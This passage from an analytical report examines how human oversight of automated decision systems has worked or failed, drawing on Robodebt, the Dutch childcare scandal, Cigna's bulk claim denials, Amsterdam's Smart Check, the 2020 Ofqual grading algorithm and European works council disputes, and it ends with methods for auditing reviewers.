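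Australia calculates benefits by the fortnight. Averaging spreads a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She has earned A$26,000 and declared everything correctly. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits. An officer who looked at her payslips would see the mistake immediately.

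The government started the robodebt scheme "in an effort to save billions of dollars", according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. Paying officers to check each file would have reduced those savings. The department wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission found the automation extremely rigid, with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

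The Canberra Times reported that a frontline worker, Ms Taylor, and other public servants told the commission that nobody had taken their concerns about the Robodebt scheme seriously. By the end of 2016 the public was heavily criticising the scheme, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

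Robodebt shows a limit of reviewing cases one at a time. The method was unlawful, so an officer who checked every sum and applied the rule faithfully would still have issued unlawful debts. Officers needed a way to get the rule changed. In two of the 57 recommendations in its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed that the agency genuinely consult frontline staff when it designs a new program, and that it set up a process for managers to review and respond to what staff tell them. The commission also recommended that independent experts be able to scrutinise the rules and algorithms, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions.

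A 2022 inquiry report, quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), used the case of a disability pensioner with a brain injury to illustrate how welfare agency employees could not override automated processes.

Expert advisers can lack authority in the same way. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

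### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program that scored childcare benefit applications on the risk that they were incorrect, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

An official in this position knows only that something is supposed to be wrong with the file. She can look for errors, but she can't check whether the program had a good reason to select it. If she finds a missing signature, it may seem to confirm the program's suspicion, although an equally careful search of unflagged files might find just as many. The secrecy also hid a risk factor that she should have rejected, which was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch regulator AP later found this use of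 nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

Telling officials the reasons might not have been enough. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, short explanations made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, and an official who shared the program's bias might have found nationality a good reason. The program caused only part of the damage. The tax authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, and tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, many of them deeply in debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Better-informed reviewers could have spared some families an investigation, but families whose investigation found a mistake would still have faced the harsh repayment rule.

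Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes beyond its earlier calls for better review and recommends that states prohibit risk profiling altogether in social security, migration and law enforcement. It keeps safeguards such as transparency and redress for other fields. The ban would have prevented the use of nationality in the Dutch scores, but it would also rule out programs that select files more accurately and fairly than officials do, which is the dilemma Green describes.

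### Cigna's bulk denials

The claim reviewers at the American health insurer Cigna were doctors with the training and formal authority to approve or deny claims. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal Cigna documents on a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the treatment billed with the patient's diagnosis and, if the pair isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, sends the claim to a company doctor for denial.

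According to the documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas spending 15 minutes on each claim would have taken 75,000 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

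One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician, whose doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna still refused to pay, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer read his medical record and decided in his favour seven months after the test.

#### The company's reply

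Cigna disputes this account. In an undated statement, it says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also says that the check takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care, and that most patients owe nothing extra after a denial. In a shorter version of the statement, Cigna (2023) says the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

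Some of this is a fair defence. If the 94 percent also held in early 2022, the software paid roughly 4.7 million claims in the same two months, and many doctors got their money sooner. Matching codes may also be a sensible way to find claims that an insurer needn't pay. But none of this answers the complaint that doctors signed denials without considering the claims, whether or not a list of matching codes counts as an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gives no other figure. It argues that its medical directors could be quick because they relied on evidence-based coverage policies and looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and other basic information on the claim.

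The software had already compared most of that information. A doctor who sees only the two codes can confirm that they don't match, but learns nothing about the patient that might justify the test anyway.

#### The litigation

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because a medical director signed off. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the reading that the plan let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). At that stage of a case, the judge mostly assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so he was interpreting the plan and did not find that Cigna's doctors had acted this way.

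The same ruling shows how hard it can be to prove that software was involved in a denial. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found that PxDx had not been used to deny the claims of three of the six patients. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the process, but had no evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that other insurers have also denied that software handled a plaintiff's claim.

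The court dismissed the demand for unpaid benefits but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. Another patient left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, so two remain. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties agreed on a new timetable under which they will argue until March 2027 over whether the two can represent other patients. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are also testifying for a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. More than three years after the patients sued, the California court has not yet ruled on whether the doctors really reviewed anything.

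### Override rates in Spain and Catalonia

A rate as low as Poland's is not enough on its own to prove rubber-stamping, as two Spanish programs with low rates show.

Police across most of Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the calculated level in 95 percent of cases. For RisCanvi, the Catalan prison program, the rate of agreement is 96.8 percent.

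| Program | Share of results that staff changed | Freedom to change the result | Staff influence on the program's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | 0.58% | Any profile, with a written reason | Counsellors entered 16 of the 24 answers |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | The risk level | Prison staff assess the risk factors |
| VioGén | About 5% | Upwards only | Police officers fill in the questionnaire |

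An override rate alone does not show how well staff catch a program's errors. Prison staff in Catalonia changed 3.2 percent of the risk levels they reviewed, which would be 32 out of 1,000. If the program got 40 of the 1,000 wrong and all 32 changes were correct, the staff would have caught 80 percent of its errors. If it got 200 wrong and the staff chose the 32 at random, they would have fixed about six.

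Officers using VioGén may raise the calculated risk level but not lower it. The rule makes sense, since a woman could die if the danger is underestimated. But an officer who considers a level too high has to leave it unchanged and is counted as agreeing with it, so the 95 percent figure can't be compared directly with the figure for a program that staff may correct in both directions.

In all three systems, staff also supply much of the information the program uses. An officer who believes a woman is in serious danger may answer an uncertain question to fit that belief, and so never need to override the result. The Polish interviews document staff shaping their answers in this way. It's plausible that this happens in the other two systems, but their override rates can't show whether it does.

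Frequent agreement with a program doesn't by itself show automation bias, whether or not anyone has measured the rate. Durham police in England used a program called HART to help decide whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation scheme. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed HART's recommendation, but they may have considered each suspect and reached the same view.

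A low override rate limits how many errors overrides can correct. Polish counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, so they can't have corrected more than that. A program that had no way to record homelessness probably misjudged at least six people in 1,000. The low rate, the five-minute interviews and the on-screen warnings are together strong evidence that the formal review rarely worked. Assessing the reviews in VioGén and RisCanvi would require knowing how often the results were wrong and whether staff changed the right ones, which the override rate doesn't measure.

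### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Appeals can reveal errors that the first reviewer missed. The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans through which many older Americans receive their public insurance. These plans often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly denied about 3.2 million approval requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. The shares for 2024 were similar.

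People appealed about 374,000 denials and at least partly succeeded in about 306,000 cases. This 82 percent success rate can't be applied to all denials, because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case. Successful appeals make up about 10 percent of all denials, but that figure leaves out wrong denials that nobody appealed, and many people with a good case give up. If a fifth of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, about 27 percent of all denials would be wrong. If half were, the share would be about 54 percent.

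The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth allege that a program used to predict how long patients need care has an error rate above 90 percent, because more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. This group is tiny and self-selected, so its reversal rate is very weak evidence of how often the program is wrong about the other 99.8 percent.

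The Medicare Advantage figures combine all denials, whether software recommended them, a nurse and a doctor reviewed the file, or both, so they can't show whether appeals overturn automated denials more often than others. A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean that the first decision was careless, since the doctor may have sent a missing test result only with the appeal. To isolate the effect of software, insurers would have to record its role in each denial, and someone would have to compare similar requests handled with and without it.

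Still, about 80 percent of those who appeal succeed, so a second look with more information often changes the result, but few people get one. Cigna expected even fewer appeals against PxDx denials, about 5 percent, according to an internal document that ProPublica saw. Former employees said the process mostly concerned bills of a few hundred dollars, which many patients would rather pay than contest. A company can truthfully say that its doctors will reconsider any denial and still save money on the people who never ask. A deployer that relies on appeals to catch its errors needs to review a sample of uncontested decisions.

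### Which systems get investigated

The cases in the public record are a poor guide to how often oversight fails, because royal commissions don't investigate benefit programs that work well and journalists rarely write about a caseworker who corrected a score in time. In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies, 10 have reviewers who catch almost nothing. If investigators look into nine of those 10 and only one of the other 90, nine of the ten published cases will describe failure, even though 90 of the 100 agencies are doing fine.

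Known cases can also understate how common failures are, because some failures stay hidden. Robodebt caused an outcry because it sent people demands for money. An applicant with a red score gets a polite rejection and doesn't know that nobody read her answers. The ICO found the problem only by asking employers, and ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees. There may be many similar systems that no one has asked about.

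It's also hard to tell from case reports which fault mattered most, because each failed system had several at once. Polish counsellors had too little time, a reason to fear overriding the profile, and a crude questionnaire. If the ministry had doubled the length of the interviews but kept the warning on the screen, counsellors might have changed more profiles, or they might not have. The natural comparison would be a successful office with the same faults, but inquiries seldom examine one. A review of 1.2 seconds leaves no time to read anything, but short reviews don't always fail. The child-protection teams in Colorado seem to have used their scores well with only minutes for each report.

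## What happened when affected people were consulted

Amsterdam's city government asked benefit recipients and their advocates about a program for screening welfare applications, and they advised the city to stop. The city continued for another 20 months and abandoned the program only after a pilot raised doubts about bias. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the program, its internal reports and statistics on how the program had treated real applicants.

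### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a system to take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and select them more accurately. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

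Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. A score above 0.56 sent the file for investigation. The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it produced its scores, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. The model was therefore trained on a group in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants. An official still had to check each flagged application, according to the government's algorithm register, algoritmes.overheid.nl.

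#### The advice to stop

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council has up to 15 members, who are benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In late 2021 the project team presented the program's purpose, data and bias analysis to the council and explained how staff would use the program. The members asked questions and then deliberated on their own, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam.

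In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It thought that treating someone's age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens without democratic control.

The city removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and went ahead. The council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts the whole council would ever have supported the idea. He may be right, and a group that would reject every version can't help much in choosing between them. But removing variables did not answer the objection about proportionality, which applied to every version.

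The consultation also came late, about two years into the project, after the city had already chosen to build the program. Council member Anke van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should have worked on other problems, such as the rising cost of living and the duty to document every change in a claimant's circumstances. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person. The elected council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

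#### What the tests found

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on recent applications. Investigators then re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. The city also checked which applicants its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, a comparison organisations rarely make before introducing a program.

| Stage | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
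|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30 percent; non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western ones | Men, by 14 percent |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationals | Men |
| Pilot, 2023 | Dutch | Women, by 22 percent |

To correct the first model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more weight to the rest. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationals, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

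The result also depended on how fairness was defined. According to Lighthouse's figures, the first model flagged 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be investigated needlessly. But 40 percent of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33 percent of those on non-Dutch applicants, so by that measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a choice about values, and benefit recipients are at least as well placed as data scientists to make it.

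The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city reported that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the program mostly led to more investigations, hardly improved the chance of finding a real problem, and was biased against women and Dutch nationals. It suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, which would be easy to fix, but it has no such simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

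Small numbers may explain part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose the pilot had covered equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 80 people, 44 of them women and 36 men. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22 percent more often, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance, so readers could disagree about whether it showed bias.

#### Why the project ended

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The elected council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

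The order of events suggests that the test data mattered more than the consultation. The city went ahead with the project in 2022 despite the Participation Council's advice, when it still believed it could correct the bias. If the pilot had shown equal treatment and fewer investigations, the city would probably have continued the project.

But the data alone did not determine the decision. De Koning and others on the team wanted another year or so to improve the model, and an inconclusive result could have justified that. Groot Wassink had to decide who should bear the risk while the city found out whether the model could be improved. By then the Participation Council had objected in writing, and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended earlier that month that the city end the project. Their objections may have made a further trial harder to defend, although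 Groot Wassink gave the bias as his reason for ending the project.

After the project ended, the city went back to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory. Claimants also lost the Participation Council, which had spoken for them. The city's executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, and the elected council did so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The timing does not prove a connection with Smart Check.

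### England's exam grades in 2020

Ofqual, the English exams regulator, consulted far more people than Amsterdam did. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual to oversee grades based on teachers' assessments and to keep results from rising excessively.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes the method. Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then predicted each school's spread of grades from its past results, adjusted for how well the new pupils had done in earlier exams. If the model predicted two A grades for a physics class of 20, the pupil ranked third would get a B at best, even if her teachers were certain she deserved an A. The model relied more on teachers' grades for very small classes, where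 its predictions were unreliable.

There was a case for adjusting the grades. Teachers' assessments would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in one year, and pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out to pupils with generous ones.

#### The consultation and the advisory group

Ofqual gave the public two weeks in April 2020 to answer 42 questions about exam grading and assessment. Its *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) reports 12,623 responses, including 4,325 from parents or carers, 3,849 from teachers and 1,939 from students. Of those who answered the question, 89 percent agreed with the aims of the grade adjustment. A smaller majority, 54 percent, agreed that relying on a school's past results was likely to be fairest, and 33 percent disagreed. One teacher feared that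 good pupils would be "unfairly penalised due to poor performance of their predecessors".

Several respondents argued that accuracy mattered more than a method that was easy to explain, and in response Ofqual's board moved simplicity to the end of its list of aims. At the same meeting, on 13 May, the board resolved to consult the exam boards, but not the public, on the final details of the model. Ofqual's *Minutes Emergency Board Meeting* (2020) record that the board left the final decisions to one of its directors, "in discussion with" the chair of the external advisory group, who was himself a board member. The group as a whole had no vote. The public learned of the resolution when the minutes came out in October, according to Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020).

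Outside experts also disagreed with Ofqual about secrecy. The Royal Statistical Society had suggested some of its fellows for the advisory group, but said the confidentiality agreement would have stopped them from commenting on the model for years. Ofqual (2020) replied that the agreement covered only confidential information from the group's discussions, and that members could comment freely on anything Ofqual had published. Even under Ofqual's interpretation, an adviser who disliked the model could not have told the public what was in it before results day.

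The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, supported keeping the model secret until then. Its *Grade adjustment in UK exams in 2020* reasoned that publication might influence the grades teachers submitted and lead others to produce confusing estimates of the results. The first reason was good until teachers submitted their grades in early June. After that, only the second remained, and outsiders could still have had about two months to examine the method.

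#### The withdrawal

Results came out on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2 percent (Research Professional News, 2020). Four days later the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades, and students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. The announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, admitted to "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes".

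Individual appeals could not have fixed this. Ofqual knew the model would give the wrong grades to some bright students at schools with poor past results. It estimated that about 0.2 percent of grades would be affected and expected appeals to correct them. But according to the minutes, it did not plan to let students appeal directly or challenge their teachers' grade or ranking.

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, drew a lesson about consultation in a statement to MPs (Ofqual, 2020): people can easily believe that a policy is fair overall, but quickly change their minds when they feel its effect on an individual. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* similarly concluded that where the regulators had tested whether the public would accept the method, they had concentrated on how grades were calculated rather than on the impact on individuals.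 Asking people about the pupil ranked third might have produced very different answers from asking them about aims.

Taylor doubted that a better algorithm would have helped. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew their calculated grades, which supports his view. So the central question was whether to grade people by statistics at all when they had not sat an exam, and the minister had settled that before the consultation began. Similarly, Haringey council asked residents how to cut council tax rebates, but not whether to cut them.

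### French works councils in court

Since 2025, several French works councils have gone to court because their employers introduced AI tools without the legally required consultation or before completing it.

In the first of these cases, a company wanted to test several AI applications and repeatedly refused to consult its works council. It began a consultation only after the council sued, according to the labour law journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025). The dispute was about whether the company had to consult the council before testing a tool or only before deciding to adopt it. The court in Nanterre held that the project had gone beyond a mere experiment because some of the tools had been in use for months, according to *Intelligence artificielle*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

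This makes it harder for an employer to avoid consultation by calling a launch a pilot. It is less clear whether a very short test needs consultation. If consultation waits for the first results, the works council can discuss evidence, but an employer that has already trained staff and signed a contract is less likely to change its mind.

| Date | Court | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | Nanterre | Pilot of several AI applications | The pilot already required consultation |
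| 15 July 2025 | Créteil | Generative AI at a press group | Use suspended |
| 29 January 2026 | Nanterre | AI at CS Group France | Consultation required |
| 10 February 2026 | Paris | Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365 | No consultation required |
| 21 May 2026 | Paris Court of Appeal | AI tools at another employer | Use suspended until the consultation is complete |

The Créteil ruling was the first to rest expressly on the introduction of new technology, as CMS's *L'IA suspendue* notes. Without that ground, an employer might argue that a tool was too minor to count as an important change in working conditions. The Paris court accepted such an argument about Copilot, a chatbot that can help staff with some of their tasks. In *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*, CMS welcomes the decision as a sign that not every AI tool needs consultation. The appeal ruling in May, described in Flichy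 Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), carries more weight but concerned different tools, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the Copilot decision.

When works councils won, they obtained information, a chance to give an opinion, and time. A commentary on Mondaq warns employers that consultation may delay a project by one or two months if the council brings in an expert. Judges have been less consistent about the right to appoint an expert, according to CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA*.

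A court that suspends a tool in this way enforces the consultation procedure but doesn't decide how carefully managers must review the tool's output. An employer that has consulted properly may go ahead without adding any human review. At least two of the disputes, Créteil and Copilot, concerned tools that help staff do their work, not programs that decide whom to hire or dismiss.

### Co-determination in Germany

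German works councils can withhold consent from technology that can monitor staff, but this right depends on what a system can record about employees, regardless of the quality of its answers. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused to stop an employer from letting its staff use ChatGPT. They used it through private accounts, and the employer couldn't see who had used it or when, so the right did not apply.

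Employers and works councils also argue about what counts as AI. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) cites disputes in which employers tried to limit the works council's influence by counting only self-learning systems. Under that definition, the provisions on AI would not cover a program that ranks staff by fixed rules, though it might still need consent as monitoring technology.

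When works councils do use their power, they tend to bargain over surveillance. In logistics and manufacturing, they have negotiated limits on using data from wearable devices to check workers' performance. In return, they accepted that the technology would make the work more efficient, whatever the effect on jobs.

#### Deutsche Telekom's agreements

Deutsche Telekom has made agreements on digital technology with its group works council since 2016. In October 2022 the company and the council agreed on an "AI Manifesto", under which only people may draw conclusions that have legal or similarly significant effects on employees. It also allows employees indirectly affected by a system's conclusion to ask the people responsible to review it.

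The company must tell staff when they are dealing with a learning machine, and may not use AI to analyse or influence their emotions. The works council receives early information about a system's data, plans for quality checks and emergency plans. It can demand an extra check if it suspects managers are breaking the agreement, and it sits with management on a joint group of experts. Related agreements on IT systems give the council a veto.

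These terms go well beyond what French works councils can win by suing for consultation, because they continue to apply after the launch. They also resemble Article 22 of the GDPR and could lead to the same problem of nominal review. Haipeter and colleagues relied on documents and on interviews with works council members, which are good evidence of what the parties agreed but poor evidence of how managers review cases.

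Telekom is also far from typical. It had more than 90,000 employees in Germany, nearly 80 percent of its workforce belonged to a union, and the German state still owned almost a third of it. The researchers chose it partly because its works council was so active. A small company's works council has the same legal rights but may have nobody who can judge a technical document.

### How often consultation takes place

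Haipeter and colleagues reviewed studies of digital projects in German companies and found that most works councils react to management's plans and try to limit the harm, but seldom help design the technology. The metalworkers' union IG Metall surveyed works councils and found that only a minority were informed and involved early in change projects. The union also ran a programme in which consultants helped works councils at nearly 100 companies deal with digital technology. It led to about 20 agreements, which mainly gave the councils procedural rights to take part in later projects. A legal right to be involved therefore doesn't guarantee much influence, even when works councils have outside help.

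Employers elsewhere in Europe also report little discussion. In 2019 the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, surveyed more than 45,000 workplaces in 33 countries. Fewer than one in four of those that used digital technology had discussed its possible effects on health and safety with staff. The survey is a weak guide to how often employers consult staff about software that grades or dismisses them, because it included ordinary computers as well as machines that set the pace of work, and covered only discussions about health and safety.

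The rate is even harder to establish for claimants and job applicants. Deployers in the EU don't have to publish their data protection assessments, so outsiders can't count how many record the views of the people affected. A regulator could find out by requesting a random sample. In the United States, federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems. These include a question about feedback on the systems with the greatest effect on people, which an agency can answer by naming a method such as usability testing. Counting those answers would show how many agencies reported using a method, but not whether any claimants took part or whether the agency changed anything.

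### Whether consultation is only for show

Critics suspect that organisations consult people to lend respectability to decisions already made. Ofqual's defence of its grades gives this suspicion some support. Its chair told MPs that 89 percent of respondents had backed the aims of the model and that all the teaching unions had supported the approach, although the public had never seen the final model. Amsterdam credits citizens with "a crucial role" in developing a program that their council had advised the city to drop. De Zwart complained more broadly that the city had used every recommended tool of responsible AI and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea.

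Organisations can gain from a consultation in this way even if the officials running it are sincere. Amsterdam's team gave the Participation Council detailed information and acted on part of its advice. But the team treated an objection to the whole project as a request to remove certain variables, and could then present those changes as a response.

Consultation changed some systems. Smart Check stopped using age as a risk factor, and Telekom's staff gained the right to have a person review a system's conclusions. French works councils stopped tools that were already in use, at least temporarily. Consultation can also help opponents, which gives an organisation that wants only approval a reason to reveal less. The Participation Council could make specific objections because the city had explained the program to it, and journalists and politicians later used the council's written advice to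 show that the city had been warned.

The cases suggest, but don't prove, that people gain more when they can delay or block a project. Telekom's terms may reflect the strength of its union as much as the law, and a French employer that loses in court may consult for a month and then launch the same tool. Court cases also give a distorted picture because they arise when an employer refuses to consult. They leave out employers that drop a bad tool after one conversation with the works council, as well as those that hold a token meeting that nobody objects to.

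## How oversight can be tested and improved

An auditor can check whether caseworkers really review their files by reading the office's procedures or by testing the caseworkers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes these as the two ends of a range. With a checklist, the auditor confirms details such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an office could pass even if its overseers catch no errors. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers count how many wrong outputs they notice and correct. This costs money and requires people who know how to run experiments, and the office may have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff.

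Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist gives no clear result. That could mean testing most high-risk systems at least once, because no checklist can show whether a caseworker would spot a wrong refusal.

### Ways to check whether review is real

#### Planting known errors

An auditor can test overseers by giving them outputs she knows are wrong and counting how many they correct. Airports already do something similar with software that adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. The EDPS recommends the technique partly because it keeps people alert when real threats are rare.

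Planting a mistake in a real claimant's file could stop her rent payments if the caseworker misses it, whereas a screener who misses a fake weapon harms nobody. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), wants providers to build in a "forced error" mode that works only in test environments, since it could cause real errors in live use. But caseworkers who know they are in a test will probably check more carefully. An office could largely avoid these problems by putting fictitious claimants in the ordinary queue and blocking their letters.

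The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions made by deleting information. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a benefits test with only wrong sums would not show whether caseworkers notice that a child has been left out of a claim. A manager who wants a good result can choose obvious errors or tell staff when to expect them.

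Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and an audit of people has to. An overseer who rejects everything catches every planted error.

#### Reviewing a random sample again

In a blind re-review, a second caseworker decides a random sample of finished cases from the original documents, without seeing the program's score or the first decision. The sample includes real errors in their real proportions. But if the program is wrong 8 percent of the time, a sample of 200 cases contains only about 16 of its errors, too few to estimate reliably what share the overseers catch. The second caseworker can also be wrong, and two caseworkers with the same training may make the same mistake. If a manager picks the cases, or lets the second caseworker see the first decision, the review tends to confirm the original decisions.

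The EDPS points out that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and does not help people outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Auditors who do this have to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate.

#### Logging time and files opened

Logs are cheap to collect and cover every case, but they are much better at revealing bad review than good. If a log shows that a reviewer spent 1.2 seconds on a medical claim, the reviewer did not consider it. But if a file stayed open for ten minutes, the caseworker may have read it carefully or may have been away from their desk. Once staff know that managers count opened documents, they can open each one without reading it. Short review times can also mislead, because an experienced caseworker may settle a simple claim quickly and correctly.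 The best use of logs is probably to pick out decisions for blind re-review.

#### Comparing overrides with later outcomes

If caseworkers paid 100 claims that the program would have refused, and later checks found that 80 of the payments were correct, then 80 percent of the overrides were right. This figure leaves out wrong refusals that caseworkers failed to override, unless someone also checks the refusals. A caseworker can also score 100 percent by overriding only the most obvious mistakes.

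Outcomes are especially hard to interpret when the program predicts behaviour. Only 18 percent of the inmates whom the Catalan program RisCanvi classed as high risk reoffended, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Prison staff almost always agree with the program, so they may be letting many errors stand. But an 18 percent risk may count as high if most inmates' risk is far lower, and close supervision may have kept some of the high-risk inmates from reoffending.

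*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests tracking the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and how often they report near misses. A rise in reports may mean either that the system has got worse or that staff have become less afraid to speak up.

### A worked audit

A hypothetical agency uses a program that recommends paying or refusing each of 10,000 claims a month, and an overseer reviews every recommendation. Auditors add 500 test cases to the queue, 100 with a planted error and 400 with a correct recommendation.

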